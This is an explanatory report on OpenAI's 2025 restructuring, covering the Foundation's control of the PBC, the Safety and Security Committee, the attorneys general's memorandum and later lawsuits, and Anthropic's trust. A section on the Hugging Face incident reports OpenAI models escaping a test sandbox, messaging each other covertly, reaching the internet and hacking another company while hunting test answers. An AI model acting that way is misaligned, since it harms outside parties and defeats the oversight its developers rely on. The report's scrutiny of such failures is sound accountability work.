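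The bigger doubt about the Foundation's control arises because seven of the eight Foundation directors OpenAI lists also sit on the PBC's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI says it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance". Sitting on both boards gives these seven a right to inspect both companies' records. But the Foundation's main sanction against a failing PBC board is to replace it, and seven of the eight directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

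The attorneys general addressed some of this. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum lets Kolter attend every PBC board and committee meeting and receive whatever the PBC's directors regularly get. Paragraph 14 required a second Foundation-only director within a year. The memorandum doesn't give that director the same right to information, although OpenAI has said the second director will also observe the PBC's board.

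### Safety decisions

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against other interests as they usually must. OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under corporate law and is also a promise to a regulator. For example, a director could not lawfully vote to release a risky model to protect the quarter's revenue.

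The same director could still argue that an early release served the mission. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A judge would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one. Not For Private Gain also criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

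Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC may require safety measures or halt a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the paragraph does not set a minimum notice period.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, but the PBC builds the models. Because a committee of one company cannot simply give orders to another, paragraph 9 calls for a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a written consent that the charity's board adopted on 15 September 2024. OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the consent by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

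Suppose the PBC wanted to use a powerful new model inside its own laboratories for six months without releasing it. Paragraph 9 lets the SSC oversee and review "model development and deployment", and paragraph 11 lets it halt a release. The contract probably determines whether the PBC would need the committee's approval for purely internal use. Bonta's office can check, because OpenAI must send it the contract and any material amendments. The contract exists because the Foundation and the PBC are separate, but the public cannot check its terms because OpenAI decided not to publish it.

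Another concession, in paragraph 4, requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions, but as Not For Private Gain pointed out, the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate, and OpenAI did not put it there.

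### Staff, resources and the signature

Supervising a company of this size takes staff, and the charity reported one employee for 2024 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Paragraph 13 is meant to address this by requiring the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent.

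On paper, that lets the Foundation assign PBC engineers to check the PBC's own safety work. But those engineers would still depend on the PBC for their careers, and most of the directors making the request would also be PBC directors. The details are in a Support and Services Agreement, which OpenAI had also not published by September 2026. Paragraph 13 does not require OpenAI to send this agreement to the attorney general, although he can demand it.

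The memorandum shows how much the charity relied on the business. Renny Hwang, who signed for the charity, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating subsidiary. Paragraph 26 confirms his authority to sign, and the charity had few alternatives because it had only one employee. Yet the charity and the business had different interests in this deal, most obviously over the size of the charity's stake. OpenAI says that the charity's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but it does not mention separate lawyers.

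### What reaches the attorneys general

Paragraph 18 gives California's attorney general regular chances to ask questions. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on that progress at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires.

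Several other terms leave the judgement to the company. The PBC's board must have a majority of independent directors, but under paragraph 15 the board decides whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgement. Boards of listed companies do this too, but it is a weak safeguard here because the attorneys general were relying on independent directors to protect the public as well as stockholders.

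Paragraph 21 requires yearly training for the shared directors on their duties to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who know both corporate and nonprofit law provide the training. An employee of the PBC therefore helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the Foundation's mission ahead of the PBC's investors.

The attorney general also relied heavily on what OpenAI told him. In paragraph 22, he based his agreement not to object on information from OpenAI and its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the charity. Paragraph 28 adds that he relied "expressly and solely" on that information and on OpenAI's other assurances. This wording partly protects him. If OpenAI left out a material fact, the condition for his non-objection fails and he has reserved all his rights, but he would first have to discover the omission.

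Bonta described a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and Jennings hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. It sets no fines, so an attorney general who believes OpenAI has broken a term must go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

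### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

Paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If the board returned the stock to the PBC, ordinary stockholders would elect the PBC's directors from then on. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission, so they would need a reason connected to it. They might argue, for example, that investors would put far more money into safe AI if the company had an ordinary board.

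The Foundation would then have to work out whether paragraph 19 applies. That paragraph requires it to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before "consenting to" a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or an amendment to the PBC's certificate that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights. The Foundation would clearly owe notice if the PBC abolished the share class by amending its certificate. Paragraph 19 does not list a simple surrender of the shares, but a cautious board would give notice of one anyway. A surrender would very probably count as a change of control, although the memorandum does not define that term, and "consenting to" fits a step the PBC proposes better than one the Foundation takes itself.

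If the notice reached Bonta's successor at 6 p.m. that Monday, it would count as filed on Tuesday 2 March, and the surrender could go ahead on 23 March. Under paragraph 20, an incomplete notice does not count as filed. If the Foundation had left out what it would receive in return, and supplied the figure on Friday 12 March, the surrender could not go ahead until 2 April. In the meantime, the attorney general could demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

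| Overseer | Must OpenAI tell it? | Could it stop the surrender? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes, 21 days ahead, if the surrender counts as a change of control | Only by persuading a court that the directors are breaching the memorandum or their duty to the mission |
| Delaware's attorney general | Yes, on the same terms | Only through a court |
| SSC | Its members would know as Foundation directors | No, though they could vote against it on the board |
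| PBC stockholders | No | No, and they would gain the right to elect directors |
| The public | No | No, but people could petition the attorneys general |

Neither attorney general has a veto. The case for an injunction would be strongest if the Foundation received little or nothing for the stock, because it would then be giving private investors control of a very valuable company.

The surrender would also weaken other protections. The approval rights in paragraph 7 last only while the Foundation holds Class N stock. Afterwards the PBC could rewrite its mission clause without asking the Foundation. The same article of the certificate contains the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The attorney general might get no warning of a change, since paragraph 19 requires notice only before the Foundation *consents* to something. The promises of an identical mission (paragraph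 3) and mission-only safety decisions (paragraph 8) do not depend on the Class N stock, so the attorney general could still sue, but possibly only after the change had happened.

### What the Foundation's stake is worth

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Nine months before the deal, press reports had put the charity's likely stake at about $30 billion. In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity, which OpenAI called a sham bid meant to disrupt its fundraising. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake. It argued that the combined OpenAI enterprise was already operating as a for-profit company, an objection that a higher price would not have resolved.

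Whether the exchange was fair depends on what the Foundation gave up, above all its right to every dollar above the investors' caps. Suppose the business eventually pays its owners a total of *D*, and the caps would have let investors take at most *C*. Leaving aside the charity's own capped stake, the old terms would have given it *D* − *C*, or nothing if *D* was smaller than *C*. The new terms give it 0.26 × *D*, ignoring the warrant and any dilution. The two are equal when *D* is about 1.35 times *C*. With an invented *C* of $1 trillion, the results are:

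| Total paid to owners | Charity's share, old terms | Charity's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation gains if OpenAI does moderately well and loses heavily if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI might make it. The caps existed for that second possibility. OpenAI has never published *C*, so outsiders cannot calculate the break-even point.

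The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, offsets some of the loss. The Foundation receives extra stock if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount grows with the price. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not disclosing how many shares were involved. It also raised the concern that the tenfold target gives the Foundation, whose committee can halt releases, a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

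The Foundation publicly disclosed its stake in its Form 990 for 2025. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it on 1 December 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $167 billion in total, made up of about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares. If the equity was still 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $539 billion. The share rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the return includes an estimate of the warrant's value but not its terms.

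The charity's 2024 return listed $14.7 million in assets. Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI announced the $130 billion stake, but the return described the charity as it stood before the exchange. Replacing the capped interests with ordinary stock made the charity's claim on the business much easier to value and report. The complexity of the earlier structure had therefore hidden important information about the value of that claim, although OpenAI could have published an estimate earlier, since it had commissioned an independent valuation for the 2019 exchange.

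### The word "safely"

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 return, a change first noticed by Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability. The stated mission is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune also wrongly described the return as the last OpenAI would file as a tax-exempt organisation. The Foundation is still a charity and filed again for 2025.

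The mission line on a tax return does not change a charity's legal purpose, which is set by its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain quoted the purpose from OpenAI's certificate in April 2025, seven months before Altman signed the return. The new mission line matches the quoted phrase exactly, and neither includes "safely". Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the returns year by year, found that OpenAI had also reworded the line in 2018, 2020 and 2021. The 2024 return's description of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

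So the new wording brought the return into line with the certificate and did not remove a legal duty. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum had preserved the certificate's mission statement as it stood at the restructuring. OpenAI had used stronger wording in the cover notice of its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), one of the contracts that put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The notice described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed" and benefits everyone. In the new structure, the corresponding legal protection for safety is the paragraph 8 rule in the PBC's certificate, which applies only to decisions that count as safety and security issues.

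## Oversight of OpenAI in the year after the agreements

The clearest public evidence that the agreements worked is the testimony of Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its questions before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony that September in an audit of OpenAI's compliance and described it as encouraging.

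According to the same audit, the public still lacked details of when and why the SSC had used its powers. Outsiders might never have heard of the delays without Musk's lawsuit, and some of them may predate the agreements, since the committee has had its authority since September 2024.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

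The SSC's best-documented power is to halt a release, which did not apply here because nothing was being released. Whether OpenAI Group PBC needs the committee's approval for an internal test probably depends on the Foundation's unpublished contract with the PBC.

The table below traces the information through the company. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but those for 27 June and 7 July come from Not For Private Gain. The first row comes from a New York Times report quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

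| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the incident | Two employees warned by email that OpenAI was not monitoring tests of its newest models properly | Top executives |
| 12 May to late May | Models in training began leaving each other unauthorised messages and reaching the internet | An internal team, by late May |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, but advised that stopping it "was not required" | The staff who responded |
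| 4 to 7 July | The models' activity crashed an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing | The leaders of the response, who did not know of the messages or grasp their importance |
| 10 to 12 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Nobody had yet made the connection |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own models, and it told Hugging Face and the public | The company's leaders, and the SSC by 21 July at the latest |

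Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack. The victim had already gone public by then. OpenAI says it found out from its own security alert, but California's attorney general later wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

The information did not get from one team in the PBC to the leaders of another, so it never reached any board. The directors of a company with a single board and no charity above it would have known no more. Meta, which has no charity above it, and Anthropic had similar accidents, and both discovered that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these, partly because OpenAI had seen early signs and not dealt with them properly.

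### When the SSC found out

OpenAI has described the SSC's part in the aftermath several times. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new security controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the SSC. None of these statements gives the date the SSC first heard that models had escaped their test environment.

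The date the committee learned of the problem would show which kind of failure occurred. If it knew in May or June and let the tests continue, it had the facts and judged them badly. If it heard only after 19 July, the Foundation's main safety body was unaware of a serious problem for about two months. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose what the SSC knew of the earlier incidents and what it did about them. The committee's minutes would presumably contain this information.

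According to the New York Times report, executives answered the employees' emailed warnings by saying that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. That looks like a safety decision made to meet a schedule. But the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions binds the PBC's *directors*, and most decisions about testing never reach a board. Unless the executives included Altman, who is a director, they may have gone against the purpose of the rule without anyone breaking it.

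The head of safety systems, who announced his departure days before the attack, and anyone who later investigated the attack could have told overseers more. In October, a dispute arose over OpenAI's "abrupt" firing of safety staff who had been involved in the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. An attorney general would want to interview these people, whoever was right in the dispute.

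### OpenAI's safety rules after the incident

By mid-August, OpenAI had paused training on models meant for release for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run for such models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had also concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

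OpenAI planned to rewrite rules in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to build or release. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the version in force dated from April 2025. Employees following that version would therefore not have learned from it that OpenAI now consisted of a charitable Foundation and a PBC, or that the SSC, a committee of the Foundation, had final authority and could order safety measures.

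In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and California's AI safety law, SB 53, under which a developer that breaks its own published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the legally enforceable one mostly covers models released to outsiders, so the enforceable commitments largely don't cover the kind of testing that went wrong in July. This narrowing has little to do with corporate structure, since any company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less.

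The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has since published a long technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, have published their own. In November, OpenAI announced that it now monitors its models in most uses, including every internal use that involves tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). These disclosures provide substantial information about the models, but much less about the people and committees that were supposed to be supervising them.

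### An audit of 20 commitments

Not For Private Gain's September audit used public information to rate OpenAI on 20 commitments from the restructuring agreements. Its authors work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and their coalition had campaigned against the restructuring. They still gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt in most cases.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
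|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets kept in California; Foundation approval of major changes; the SSC's contractual approval right; Kolter's right to observe the PBC's board; meetings with the attorney general; 21-day notices; directors' training |
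| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual mission report |

Four of these ratings each depend on a document the public could not read. The SSC's approval right is in its contract with the PBC, and the PBC's support for the Foundation is in the Support and Services Agreement. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and the mission report did not exist yet.

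Another six depend on what happens in private, such as whether Kolter attends PBC board meetings, whether the shared directors complete their training, and whether senior staff meet the attorney general. So for half of the commitments, the audit could establish little more than that nobody had heard of a problem. "Presumed compliant" is a generous label for that, and it would be a mistake to add the eight presumed ratings to the five confirmed ones and conclude that OpenAI had met 13 commitments.

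The three worst ratings also need some caution. The audit marks the mission-only rule as potentially breached because of the Hugging Face incident and others like it. These incidents don't show that directors put profit first, since the directors may have been careless or never have been asked. On independence, the audit acknowledges that the board meets a narrow definition, because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but it objects to the other directors' business ties.

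### Shared directors

At the start of July 2026, Kolter was the only one of eight Foundation directors who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Later that month OpenAI appointed two more directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only.

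Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, reviewed the first year in *OpenAI Report Card*, which called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move. The timing gives some reason to suspect this, but the agreements required only that the second director stay off the PBC's board, and Christiano also brought the kind of safety expertise that Not For Private Gain had called for.

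The appointment changed the voting arithmetic only slightly. Suppose the Foundation's board needed a simple majority of its members to replace the PBC's directors. Just before the July appointments, that meant five votes out of eight, so Kolter would have needed four shared directors to vote with him. With 11 directors, it means six votes, so Kolter and Christiano together would still need four shared directors, though they could now look for them among nine instead of seven. They would have needed only three if OpenAI had not put Vélez and Vince on the Foundation's board.

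### Directors' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. These ties include links to Nubank, BNY and Quora, which are all OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to various chatbots. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

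Altman's interests are the largest. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his personal stakes in roughly nine companies doing business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. About $1.7 billion is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The coalition also points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras.

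Much of this came out through *Musk v. Altman*. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept directors with a stake in a supplier out of decisions about that supplier, because the details of its conflict policy were not public. Keeping them out is one way a company can manage such conflicts, and a stake alone doesn't prove that OpenAI paid too much.

Directors of simpler companies also own shares in suppliers, but OpenAI has a second board, the Foundation's, which should be able to review a deal like the Cerebras contract independently. Altman and D'Angelo sit on both boards, which makes the second board less useful as a check. The agreements also don't clearly require the Foundation to approve a supply contract, even a very large one, because the list of decisions that need its consent covers sales of the company's assets and changes to its governance, but not purchases.

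### Who does the Foundation's checking

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its recruits include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs its programme on making society more resilient to AI. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone on the staff worked on overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

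Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that this was a choice. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That division of labour is sensible for research, since the PBC has the models and the computers, but it works badly for oversight, which is supposed to catch the PBC's failures to ensure safety.

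The SSC's members are part-time. In the summer of 2026 they would have had to follow an investigation involving roughly 1,200 AI agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as the questions about Astra. Any PBC staff they borrowed would be checking their own managers' work. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish figures for the money, people and technology it gives the committee.

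### The missing mission report

The agreements require the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due by 28 October 2026. Not For Private Gain had not seen one in September. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's homepage listed posts about health data, weather forecasts for small farmers and Christiano's appointment, but no mission report. The PBC is responsible for the report and might publish it elsewhere, but there was still no sign of one in early December.

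If the PBC did miss the date, the breach would be easy to prove and easy to fix. It would also leave the public without the only regular account of the mission it is promised under the agreements. The audit had suggested eight topics for the report, any of which the PBC could have covered in a few pages. They included how OpenAI defines a "safety and security" decision, when the SSC had used its powers, and whether it would keep those powers if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

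### Investigations and California's lawsuit

By the end of 2026, several government bodies were investigating OpenAI. In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general began looking into its treatment of users, and New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, children and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into Altman's business dealings. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

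California went further than OpenAI's other overseers. It opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper supervision. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them.

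The allegation that bears most on what overseers can see is that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, by the state's account, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

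OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has yet tested either account.

If the allegation is true, it reflects badly on the October 2025 agreements. Bonta had more access to OpenAI than any other outside overseer. Senior PBC staff had to be available for regular meetings with his office, and the company had to give him timely information about its operations. He could also demand documents under charity law. He still had to issue subpoenas, and he complained that the replies were useless. He describes a company that withheld documents. He knew which company to ask, and nothing in the complaint's introduction suggests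 that its subsidiaries confused him.

The laws cited at the head of the complaint are California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could also have used against a company with no charity attached. One likely reason for his choice is that the case allows him to seek civil penalties, whereas the memorandum contains no fines. However, the complaint's introduction treats the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

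### The planned share sale

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), after investors had valued it at $852 billion. In August its finance chief told employees that it would be publicly listed in 2027 or sooner. Because the filing is confidential, the SEC's staff can read the Form S-1, but the public cannot until OpenAI files it openly.

Ten state attorneys general and EyesOnOpenAI have urged the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI. The attorneys general asked it to examine Altman's dealings with companies he partly owns, and EyesOnOpenAI sent it a letter about governance. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) summarised the letter for investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They warned that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the PBC's directors, because that power comes from its Class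 N stock, which is separate from its ordinary shares. The PBC's certificate also gives special treatment to safety and security decisions without defining them, so investors cannot tell how much of the business the Foundation may veto.

The coalition wants the SEC to pause the sale, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI discloses these risks. This is an indirect way to enforce a charity's mission, since the SEC's role is to protect investors, but it might work. Form S-1 covers dealings with insiders, so OpenAI's filing should describe contracts like the one with Cerebras, and OpenAI may have to attach the SSC's contract with the PBC if it counts as material. Aguilar and Bracy worry about the timing, however, because the SEC has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

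## Anthropic's trust before the share sale

The structure that binds Anthropic to its mission has far fewer parts than OpenAI's. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), with no charity above it. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. Despite this simplicity, outside observers could not establish for the next three years how easily stockholders could overrule the trust.

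### The 2023 design

Anthropic argued in 2023 that PBC status alone, which leaves directors answerable only to stockholders, was too weak for a technology that might harm people who never deal with the company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that compensate them for harm, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure managers tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market first.

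The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI, but they have no duty to put safety first.

The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which has almost no financial value. The stock first let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Each increase depended on a date or a fundraising total, whichever came first, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in the power partly so that it could correct the design, which was experimental, and partly because it thought young companies work better with fewer parties to consult.

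Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They own no Anthropic stock, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, wrote that a separate agreement lets trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

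The trust's designers let the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust in court. They have much more reason to sue trustees who neglect investors than trustees who neglect the public. The LTBT is not a charity, so it lacks the supervision that attorneys general give charities.

The designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe". It reasoned that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try, so there had to be a way to fix it. The required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power.

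### What outsiders could read

Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, unlike a charity, does not have to file annual public documents with the IRS. But Delaware will supply a company's certificate of incorporation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's in 2024 and shared it. The certificates show, for example, that Anthropic reworded its public benefit after 2021, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit.

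Several other documents stayed private, and the certificate made little sense without them.

| Document | What it governs | Public in early October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Class T rights, board seats, votes needed to amend the certificate | Yes, from Delaware |
| Trust agreement | The trustees' duties and how others can change the trust | No |
| Agreement between the trust and the company | What information trustees can demand | No, apart from the lawyers' summary |
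| Investors' Rights Agreement | Board decisions that need more than a simple majority | No |
| Voting Agreement | Possibly, how the trust must use its votes | No |

The Investors' Rights Agreement could have left a trust-elected majority with little power to act on its own. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found a clause in the certificate under which certain board decisions might need the support of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of all directors. A trust-elected majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would fall just short. The certificate left the list of decisions to the private agreement. If the list was long, the trust's directors could block major decisions but not make them on their own. Anthropic removed the clause from the certificate in September 2026, although the private agreement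 may still give the preferred stockholders' director special powers.

### Was the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman set out the main criticism in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), before he saw the certificate. If stockholders can rewrite the trust, the threat of doing so could be enough to stop trustees from acting against them. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority a rewrite would require, and a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold much of the stock. He suspected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement private because its terms were weak. He insisted that the public should be able to see how much power the trust had, but not that it should have more.

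Commenters replied that "powerless" was too strong, since legal limits on a power don't abolish it. One suggested the opposite motive for secrecy, that the trust's terms were strong and might alarm investors. The largest investors presumably knew the terms already, so this motive is hard to believe in their case. Stein-Perlman also worried that stockholders could subvert the trust by using their right to enforce it. He later reported being advised that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules.

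Stein-Perlman said that an Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had told him he expected the company to publish more about its governance. When the trustees appointed a new member in July 2026, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stressed that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. That answers concerns about the trustees' self-interest, but the critics had complained about the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published in early October.

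### The 75% and 85% thresholds

Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) quoted two alternative sets of numerical requirements for stockholders to approve changes to the trust's rights. Both became harder to meet in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1:** all voting stock together | 75% | 85% |
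| **Route 2:** founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| and other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

Under the first route, holders of just over 25% of the votes could originally block a change, and later just over 15% was enough. The second route always required the founders' support. Anthropic has seven founders with roughly equal stakes, so four could supply a majority of the founders' stock, but 75% would take six.

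By August 2026 each founder owned about 2% of the company, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Together they held about 14%, slightly too little to block the 85% route if every share had a vote. But the 85% is calculated without non-voting stock, and Amazon's and Google's shares had no votes. If only a tenth of Anthropic's stock was non-voting, the founders would have 15.6% of the votes, enough to block that route. So if the founders voted together, they could probably protect the trust from the other investors.

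Amending these parts of the certificate also required 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that meant six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors. This requirement would have protected the trust well if there had been no other way to weaken it.

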